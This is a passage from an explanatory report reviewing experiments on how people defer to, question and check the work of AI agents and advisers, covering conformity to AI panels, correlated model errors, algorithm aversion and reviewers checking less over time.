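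An AI employee with a first name and a place on the team may be closer to the peer's story, whose errors the workers almost always accepted. That comparison is also imperfect, because Radhika was supposed to be a human colleague whose experience the chatbot was passing on, and the women may have trusted her rather than the software. Wadhwa and colleagues call this a reasonable habit misapplied here, since real colleagues usually know what works locally and have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

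The official voice could also lose its effect with use. Each woman saw single exchanges in a style she wasn't used to from a chatbot. After a few months of formal messages, she might stop slowing down for them.

### Speaking up to an algorithmic boss

One of the ASHAs stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. She thought she would learn faster if she could ask her phone. If others feel the same way, they may tell an AI manager about problems they would hide from a human one.

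Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, ran three experiments on a Chinese research platform. Participants imagined working for either a human manager or an AI system called Leaoid, which decided their tasks, appraisals and pay. In each scenario the boss asked for comments, usually on a plan of its own, and the participants had some reason to give them. They then rated how willing they were to speak up on a scale from 1 to 9.

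They were more willing to speak up to the algorithm in all three. The averages were 7.13 against 6.70 among 186 people, 7.06 against 6.44 among 198, and 7.26 against 6.96 among 453. The differences are modest, and most people said they would speak up to either kind of boss.

In the experiment with 198 people, the gap between the algorithm and the human boss depended on the type of problem. When the boss had to fix an unfair division of work, willingness was 7.15 for the algorithm and 6.26 for the human. When the boss had to settle conflicts within the team, the scores were 6.96 and 6.63, no longer a significant difference. Wang and colleagues think people doubt that an algorithm can handle emotional matters and so see no point in advising it. But in the raw averages, about two-thirds of the narrowing came from people being more willing to talk to the human.

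In the largest experiment, participants also rated the algorithm as fairer (7.53 against 7.05) and safer to be honest with (7.11 against 6.59). Wang and colleagues argue that expecting fair treatment makes people feel safe, and that feeling safe makes them speak up. This fits the idea that software can't be offended. But participants reported fairness, safety and speaking up at about the same time, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption.

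Hofling's questionnaire showed that what people say they would do is a poor predictor of what they do when a superior is involved. Speaking up was also easy for Leaoid's subordinates, because the boss had just asked for criticism. An employee who finds an error in an AI team leader's work will often have to raise it without being asked.

Wang and colleagues also adjusted two of the three comparisons for how well participants thought the boss could handle suggestions. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate fear, but if people think an algorithm is worse at acting on complaints, the adjustment removes one of the main reasons they might stay silent.

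People may also find it easier to refuse unethical orders from a machine. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lanz and colleagues in which employees were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

Evidence from people who really work under algorithms is less encouraging. *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) reports on 351 employees of the Chinese delivery platform Meituan and their supervisors. Employees spoke up less when algorithms did more to direct, schedule and monitor their work, apparently because they felt less responsible for improving things. They spoke up more when algorithms gave them more feedback on their performance. The study didn't randomly assign any of these conditions, and it measured whether people offered suggestions at work in general, not whether they told an algorithm it was wrong.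 But it does cover people's sense of responsibility, which the Leaoid scenarios leave out and which matters because a person can feel safe criticising the system that manages them and still think that fixing it is someone else's job.

### Changing the machine's rank

No published experiment appears to have tested seniority directly with a modern AI agent, by giving people identical work from an agent called a junior, a peer or a senior and counting the errors they let through. ALEX-3 was always a subordinate, Leaoid was always the boss, and the ASHAs' chatbots had no rank in the workers' own teams. The closest tests used robots, and their results were mixed.

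In the best controlled of these experiments, *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), people did a sorting and assembly task with a partner introduced as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. The partner was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The same man played the human partner and, out of sight, operated and spoke for both robots. He followed one script throughout and didn't know which rank participants had been told, so he couldn't adjust his behavior to fit it.

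Hinds and colleagues expected people to rely more on a robot supervisor and to feel less responsible for the task. *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), which later summarized the study, reports that people did not feel less responsible when the robot was their supervisor. They felt more responsible with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate.

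Some of the managers Wiles and colleagues studied likewise took more responsibility for a "tool" than for an "employee". A name and a human manner could therefore do more than rank to make people feel less responsible. But people who feel responsible don't necessarily catch more errors, and results from a robot that sorts parts may not apply to an agent that drafts a budget.

In a 2021 experiment at the University of Toronto, a higher rank made a robot less persuasive. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat gave 32 people memory and attention tasks and had a Pepper robot try to change their answers. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* explains that for half the participants, the robot ran the experiment and controlled the rewards and penalties, while for the rest it was an assistant and a human was in charge. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should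 Use This Trick* describes the robots as more persuasive as peers than as authority figures.

People may have resented a machine with power over their money, or doubted that it had any right to that power. If office workers react the same way, giving an AI agent a senior title could lead staff to question it more, including when it is right. But each group had 16 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The machine's control over money could also have mattered more than its rank.

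Karli and colleagues found the opposite tendency when the robot made an obvious mistake. They had 39 people follow two recipes at a pretend stove while a robot arm passed them the ingredients. The robot handed over one wrong ingredient in each recipe, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage. The "supervisor" robot announced every step. The "subordinate" robot said it was still learning and needed supervision, and it waited for people to ask for each item.

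People tended to go along with the supervisor even when it was wrong. One participant picked up the mushroom, checked the recipe on the screen, evidently saw the problem and put the mushroom in the pot anyway. A prompt to check more carefully would not have helped, because this person had already checked the robot's work and still did not override it.

It is unclear how much of this was due to rank. The supervisor led people through the recipe, while the subordinate's partners had just said aloud which ingredient they wanted, which must have made a wrong one harder to ignore. The subordinate had also warned them that it was inexperienced. Since nobody was going to eat the meal, some participants may have thought a wrong ingredient wasn't worth arguing about.

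## Experiments on agreeing with a group of AI advisers

Each person in those experiments dealt with a single machine. An office can have several AI agents, and a reviewer who doubts one may find that two others agree with it. People tend to follow a group of AI advisers, apparently more because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy than because they fear standing out. But agreement is a poor sign of accuracy when the agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

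### From students to robots

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked 123 college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The rest of each group worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the students went along with the group's error 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three quarters. Even a dissenter whose answer was worse than the majority's cut them to 9%, so hearing any disagreement evidently helped.

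Asch's result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid a franc for each right answer. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects to the usual retelling of Asch's experiment because about 68% of answers in his critical rounds were independent.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) later had 60 adults judge the lines alone, with three people, or with three small humanoid robots. The adults made more mistakes when the three people gave wrong answers, but the robots' wrong answers had no detectable effect. Among 43 children aged seven to nine, the robots' wrong answers did increase mistakes, and 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answers. There were two wrong lines to choose from, so about half would have matched by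 chance.

Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the children may have been yielding to the adult who introduced the robots. They add that a robot usually has an owner, who may exert pressure through it, as the human sponsor of an office AI agent could.

Adults can judge the length of a line without advice, so these experiments reveal little about harder judgments. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports that adults have resisted robots in many studies but not all, and that people looking for information seem to be influenced about equally by computers, robots and humans. In the paper's own study, a robot defended a wrong solution to a geometry problem in front of 22 secondary school students, all of whom had already produced evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's solution immediately and 11 more did so after a debate. The study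 had no human tutor for comparison, but the robot clearly didn't need a majority to change most students' minds, only a plausible argument, which an AI agent can nearly always supply.

### Separating evidence from pressure

A person who follows a group may be using its answers as evidence (informational influence) or trying to fit in (normative influence). To tell these apart, researchers need to know how strong the evidence is. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) used a task in which they could calculate this exactly.

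Sixty people in the US, recruited online, played an assistant physician who had to choose between appendicitis and another bowel illness, sigmoid diverticulitis. In each of 52 cases, they learned one symptom and saw up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each diagnosis had a 66.7% chance of pointing to the right illness. Participants were told that each clinician had independent information about the patient. They then chose an illness and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. They earned a little extra for a correct choice and for a realistic level of confidence.

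Suppose that the symptom points to illness A and two clinicians diagnose B, and that both illnesses were equally likely to begin with. If the patient has B, the symptom is misleading (probability 1/3) and both diagnoses are right (2/3 each). If the patient has A, the symptom is right and both diagnoses are wrong. Bayes' rule gives

P(B) = (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

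One diagnosis cancels out the symptom, which leaves the other diagnosis. A participant who relies only on the evidence should therefore choose B and be 67% sure. Someone who is 80% sure has given the clinicians more weight than their accuracy justifies.

Zhong and colleagues put a number on that weight. In this case, their model reduces to

ln(P(B) / P(A)) = (2a − s) × ln 2

where a is the weight a person puts on each diagnosis and s is the weight they put on the symptom. If both are 1, the odds of B are 2 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. For the participant who is 80% sure, the odds are 4 to 1, so if s is 1, a must be 1.5. Because the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate, Zhong and colleagues treat any additional weight on one kind of clinician as normative influence.

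Participants used advice from both humans and AIs. They became more confident as the evidence grew stronger, at about the same rate whether humans or AIs supplied it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that humans and AIs had similar informational influence, although their test could rule out only a large difference.

The average weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for a human diagnosis and 0.87 for an AI diagnosis. The human-AI difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). In the worked case, these weights would make a participant about 60% sure of B after two human diagnoses and 56% after two AI diagnoses (ignoring a slight general preference for appendicitis). Both figures are below 67%, so the typical participant trusted the symptom too much and did not defer too much to either kind of adviser.

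Participants also followed their symptom more often when a human clinician agreed with it (84%) than when an AI did (78%). Zhong and colleagues attribute this difference to normative influence, but that explanation is less secure than the finding itself, because the clinicians were icons on a screen and nobody could approve or disapprove of the participant's choice. As they acknowledge, participants may have doubted that the AIs were as accurate as the humans. Participants may also have thought of several AI clinicians as one system. In either case, they would have given the AI advice slightly less weight because they thought it was weaker evidence.

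In the second study, 50 people saw cases in which three AI advisers disagreed with one human, or three humans disagreed with one AI. The accuracy of each kind of adviser varied from case to case and was always shown in a bar chart. In one example, three AI clinicians with 65% accuracy diagnose one illness, while a human clinician and the symptom, both 55% accurate, point to the other. By Bayes' rule, the AIs' diagnosis is 81% likely to be correct.

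The preference for humans disappeared, and participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, 0.30. They followed the three advisers 75% of the time when each was more accurate than the lone adviser, but only about 32% of the time when each was less accurate. Whether the three were human or AI made no difference. This suggests that a visible track record matters more than the kind of adviser. But participants also used the evidence poorly. They chose the likelier illness 68% of the time when its probability was 0.56 and no more often when it was 0.99. If the charts confused people and led them to discount all advice, a preference for human advice would have been harder to detect.

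### Panels of one, three and five AIs

People might find advice harder to resist when every adviser is an AI and they all agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

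The advisers were simple statistical models, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o turned their reasons into short explanations. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

Going from one AI to three raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task and median accuracy from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks. People generally did not become more likely to switch to the AIs' answer as the panel grew.

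Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-AI panel. The middle columns show overreliance, the share of right answers that participants changed to the panel's wrong one. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that participants corrected when the panel was right.

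| Task | Gave up a right answer: all three AIs agreed | Gave up a right answer: one AI dissented | Corrected a wrong answer: all three AIs agreed | Corrected a wrong answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter roughly halved overreliance, much as an ally helped Asch's students. But it also made people less willing to accept good advice. They stuck to their own answers more often without getting better at telling when they should. In the income task, final accuracy in these disagreements was slightly lower with a dissenter (51%) than without one (57%). The differences in the other two tasks could be due to chance.

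Some of what looks like conformity here is sensible. If the AIs' errors were independent, three that agreed would be right 93% of the time, and a majority of two against one would be right only 70% of the time. Someone who is right 64% of the time alone should usually defer to the first group and has little to gain from following the second. Asch's students had no such reason to conform, because they could see the lines. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not decide when an AI would dissent, so the models agreed on some cases and split on others, and the cases that split them may have been harder for people too.

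With five AIs, a lone dissenter again made people switch less often in the reoffending task (38% against 67%) and the dating task (42% against 65%). In the income task, the fall from 88% to 74% was not significant. However, the dissenter did not significantly help people keep correct answers in any task. When the panel split three to two, advice did not improve accuracy, and confidence fell in two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba think the close split confused people.

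Few participants seem to have felt much social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average ratings of how pushy the AIs were ranged from about 1 to 1.6. Some participants did feel pressure, including one who said of a majority, "I felt I had to go along." People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups, the one that saw five AIs in the reoffending task, and one such correlation out of nine could easily be due to chance.

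Of the 348 people, 88 saw three AIs with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. On average, they did not conform significantly more than people who saw the plain version. They switched to the panel's answer 63% of the time in the income task, compared with 64% for the plain panel. The figures were 41% and 40% in the reoffending task, and 52% and 45% in the dating task. None of these differences was significant. The human features also did not significantly change how responsible people thought the AI was for the outcome. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, managers shifted blame to agents when their firms listed the agents on an organisation chart. The results here are some evidence against the idea that a name and a face are enough to cause that shift.

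The comparison has two weaknesses. Tsuchiya and Baba separately recruited the people who saw the human-like panel, instead of randomly assigning everyone to one version or the other. They also gave the human-like advisers faces but no job titles, rank or endorsement from an employer.

### Three agents on the same model

Suppose a firm's invoice agent, budget agent and compliance agent all recommend a payment. The manager who has to approve it sees three colleagues in agreement, but if the agents run on the same model, they may all miss the same problems.

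If the two clinicians were copies of one system that always gave the same diagnosis, the second diagnosis would add no information. The evidence would then be one diagnosis for B and one symptom for A, and the probability of B would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

The office example works the same way. In the invented figures below, each of the three agents correctly decides whether to pay or hold 90% of 1,000 invoices. In one column, their errors are independent. In the other, 80 invoices contain something that misleads the underlying model, so all three agents get them wrong, and the remaining errors are independent.

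| Result for 1,000 invoices | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents right | 729 | 861 |
| The agents disagree | 270 | 59 |
| All three agents wrong | 1 | 80 |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 91.5% |

When the agents mostly make the same errors, a unanimous answer is hardly more reliable than one agent's answer. The agents also agree on more invoices, 941 instead of 730, so the manager gets fewer warnings. Suppose the manager had independently reached the right answer on 50 of the 80 invoices that all three agents got wrong. If the manager switched to the agents' answer as often as people did in the reoffending task (58%), the manager would give up 29 of those right answers.

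AI advisers may make the same mistakes even when their models come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

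Related models can make even more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two versions of Meta's Llama both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same developer and more accurate models both tended to agree more on their errors. As agents improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

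A firm can measure this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For any two agents in the invoice example, that share would be about 5% if their errors were independent and 67% if they were mostly shared. The firm could audit a few hundred past invoices to see which column it is closer to.

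Agents running on the same model can still add evidence if they have different information. A compliance agent that looks up the vendor's bank details in a separate register may catch a fraud that the invoice agent could not have seen. If it only reads the invoice agent's memo, its approval adds much less evidence.

Job titles could make AI agents seem more independent of each other than they are. Three agents called "accounts analyst", "budget controller" and "compliance officer" sound more like three people with different training than three windows of the same chatbot do. If participants in Zhong and colleagues' first study discounted AI advice because they saw the AI clinicians as one system, separate titles might remove a suspicion that would be useful in an office. Neither that study nor Tsuchiya and Baba's tested this, because neither gave its advisers different jobs or ranks.

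Both studies also collected one-off judgments from strangers who worked alone and had at most a few pounds at stake. A manager works with the same agents repeatedly and can learn which of them tend to be wrong together. The manager also has human colleagues, who may make it easier or harder to object. Franzen and Mader also studied strangers, and they leave open whether group pressure is stronger among people who know each other or friends find it easier to disagree.

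Asch's work suggests that a dissenting colleague's later behaviour also matters. In one version of his experiment, an ally gave right answers for six rounds and then joined the majority. The student being tested immediately began making errors about as often as students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room for an appointment. Likewise, a manager who questions the agents' recommendations may find it harder to continue once the only other sceptic in the department starts approving them.

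## Deference to algorithmic advice, and what familiarity does to checking

Most people in those experiments used their AI advisers for only one session. A manager who approves an agent's work every week will see it make mistakes, and may then see it do well for months. Seeing mistakes tends to make people rely on an algorithm less, sometimes less than they should. Long runs of good work tend to make them check less, which is often reasonable but makes them more likely to miss a rare, serious error.

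### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict from application files how well students had done on an MBA course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. All then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it.

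This choice cost them money, because the model beat the participants in all five of the paper's studies. In another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Of the participants who saw both the model and a human perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly put people off the human.

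Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. They had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds) and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only took an average. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved:

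weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the other. So the word "algorithm" increased deference, but not to excess. Even advice from one random stranger should generally get a weight of about 0.5, and this advice pooled the guesses of 415 strangers and was one pound off.

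The two findings are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier study's control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than the human. Watching it err drove people away. The alternative to the algorithm also differed. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, while most of the earlier participants chose between a model's judgment and their own, which people tend to overrate. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues made people choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

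Whether people prefer AI to humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which varied with the domain and how the AI was labeled.

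On this account, staff would accept an invoice agent more readily than one that writes performance reviews, whatever their titles. They might also become warier as an agent gains authority. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about which adviser to consult, and in 38% of choices about which to let act on their behalf. But choosing an adviser is different from checking its work, and a general preference for AI or for humans doesn't show whether people defer more to an "AI employee" than to an "AI tool".

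### What people know about the adviser

A job title could affect deference if people take it as a sign of quality. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that information suggesting that advice was good was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it. Reviewers might rely a good deal on an agent's title if they know nothing else about the agent, but they have little need of it if they know the agent's error rate.

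People may also start with high expectations of any AI. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. People who didn't know the AI's accuracy did worse with the 20% adviser than alone, and the loss disappeared when they learned it. Knowing the accuracy made little difference to how much people relied on the 60% adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the misplaced reliance on the weaker advisers entirely to people expecting too much of AI.

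In the game-show study, information about accuracy made people more sceptical of a bad adviser but did not change their reliance on a good one. In the MBA study, watching a good model work made people too sceptical of it. The results may differ because participants in the game-show study read a percentage, whereas those in the MBA study saw the model get individual predictions wrong. A manager who remembers an agent's two worst mistakes may likewise judge it more harshly than its record deserves.

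### How often professionals accept a language model's errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often dermatology physicians switched from a correct answer to an AI's incorrect one. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

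Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help. But averages can hide harmful deference, so Chanda and colleagues looked separately at cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians adopted CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and gave up their own right answer in 17 of 48 (35%).

Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that a citation supported the answer.

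| Physician's response | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Switched to the right answer when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Only two of 25 physicians deferred to a wrong answer from CORA when they saw no support for it, but 15 of 23 did when the answer seemed to have a source. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the apparent support. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing to see the citation as support, and the wrong answers that seemed well sourced may also have been more plausible.

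The study also required physicians to assess every citation before answering again. Few workplaces require that much checking, so overreliance could be more common in ordinary practice. But the physicians weren't working with the best available model. A stronger one would make fewer errors, though the remaining errors might be harder to recognise.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes how people worked with an AI whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who let little of it into their own work tended to read the task carefully first, verify the AI's response and then work more independently, while those who let in a lot kept returning to the AI's text. The first approach is harder for a manager asked to approve a finished memo, because the agent has done the task before the manager reads anything.

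In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed reported some caution about using a model's output without further review, although they used such models heavily. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time. Neither survey shows how many errors these people catch. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues observed tested their agent's code but often missed the defects.

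### Reliable systems and rare errors

Researchers studied how pilots and plant operators supervise automatic systems long before language models existed. They call it "complacency" when people monitor a reliable system too little, and "automation bias" when people follow a system's output instead of checking for themselves. Automation bias can lead a manager to approve a wrong payment because an AI agent recommended it, or to overlook a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

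Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

Rare errors are also harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had learned that there was usually nothing to find, and stopped looking sooner. The same percentages may not apply to reading a budget, but a reviewer who has just passed 99 clean memos has a similar reason to hurry through the next.

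### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's mathematics score. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew which accuracy to expect, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

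Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, opened fewer of its sections and followed the recommendations more often. The evidence is strongest for the difference in time. It is less clear whether their decisions were worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. It is statistically significant only on a second measure, which also accounts for how confident the recruiters were in each decision.

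Recruiters in the experiment made better decisions with either the high-quality or the low-quality AI than with none, but an exaggerated version of the result has become better known. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Recruiters with the better AI also overruled it, which doesn't quite fit the image of someone asleep at the wheel. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have rejected at least ten or eleven correct recommendations for every 100 applications. They seem to have put in too little effort to overrule the AI well. Collins argues that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense where the AI is more accurate than its reviewer and all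 errors cost about the same. It is less convincing for payments, where one error might cost $50 and another $50,000.

More experienced recruiters departed from the AI's advice more readily. They outperformed inexperienced recruiters when working with the weaker AI but did worse than them with the stronger one. A senior manager may therefore review an unreliable agent well but too often overrule a reliable one when it is right.

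Recruiters also read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect but that the words might have. If he is right, a flattering introduction can reduce effort by itself, and a senior job title might do the same. The experiment can't show whether he is right, because the words and the percentages changed together.

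### Whether reviewers check less over the months

The recruiters worked for only an hour, which is too short to form much of a habit. Yu and colleagues analysed 11,429 code reviews spanning seven months. Overall, approval of AI agents' code rose as reviewers gained experience, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving, 28% becoming less so and the rest not changing. The agents' submissions did not get noticeably smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so a general turn towards leniency cannot explain the rise.

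Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these records better than justified trust does. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate held steady commented as much as before. The researchers argue that if the trust were justified, reviewers would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

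That argument is weak, because a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to spend less time looking for them. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection. Reviewers often comment to point out a problem, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Yu and colleagues also found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the explanation that all the agents simply improved over the year. But the reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved the code itself.

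Records from Anthropic's coding agent are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. But if 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful user would approve just as many. The post also announces a feature that replaces most of these requests, so Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective. Its earlier study of the agent, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often and attributed this to a shift in how they supervise it.

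Developers' own accounts differ on whether they become more or less careful with AI coding tools over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another was spending more time on whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. Evidence over longer periods is scarce, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, calls for more research that follows such teams over time.

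The open-source reviewers became more approving even though they had no organisation chart. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, daily use of AI did not produce the pattern seen at firms that had AI agents on their organisation charts. Habit and formal recognition may therefore have separate effects.

### When checking less is right

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 payment memos a month. At first, 10% contain an error, and the reviewer catches 60% of those. A year later, the agent makes far fewer errors, and the reviewer reads the memos much less attentively.

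| Per 1,000 memos | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with an error | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 8 |

The reviewer now catches a third of the share of errors they used to catch, yet the firm lets through only eight errors a month, a fifth as many as before. With the old level of care, it would let through four. If careful reading takes $5 more of the reviewer's time per memo, it costs $5,000 a month. At first this caught 40 additional errors, at $125 each, but now it would catch only four, at $1,250 each. If a typical error costs the firm $300, close reading was worth the money at first but no longer is.

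In a model from Dell'Acqua's paper, a choice that is sensible for the reviewer can still be bad for the firm. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one 0. The reviewer can accept the AI's recommendation or check it, which reveals the right answer for certain but subtracts C from that value. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.10. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about a case, the reviewer checks, and the decision is always right. If a better AI has an 8% chance of being wrong, the reviewer accepts its recommendation, and the decision is right only 92% of the time. The reviewer prefers the better AI, because 0.92 is more than the 0.90 left after checking, but the firm gets worse decisions.

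The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make better decisions, because they keep checking when others have stopped. This assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected many correct recommendations.

The eight errors missed in the payments example could do more damage than the original 40 if each cost more than five times as much. That is plausible if the agent's developers have fixed the common, cheap mistakes but not the unusual ones, such as accepting a convincing but fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details. Irreversible errors deserve the most attention, because a firm can recover an overpayment from a regular supplier but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The number of missed errors would also return to 40 a month if the firm trusted the agent with five times as many memos.

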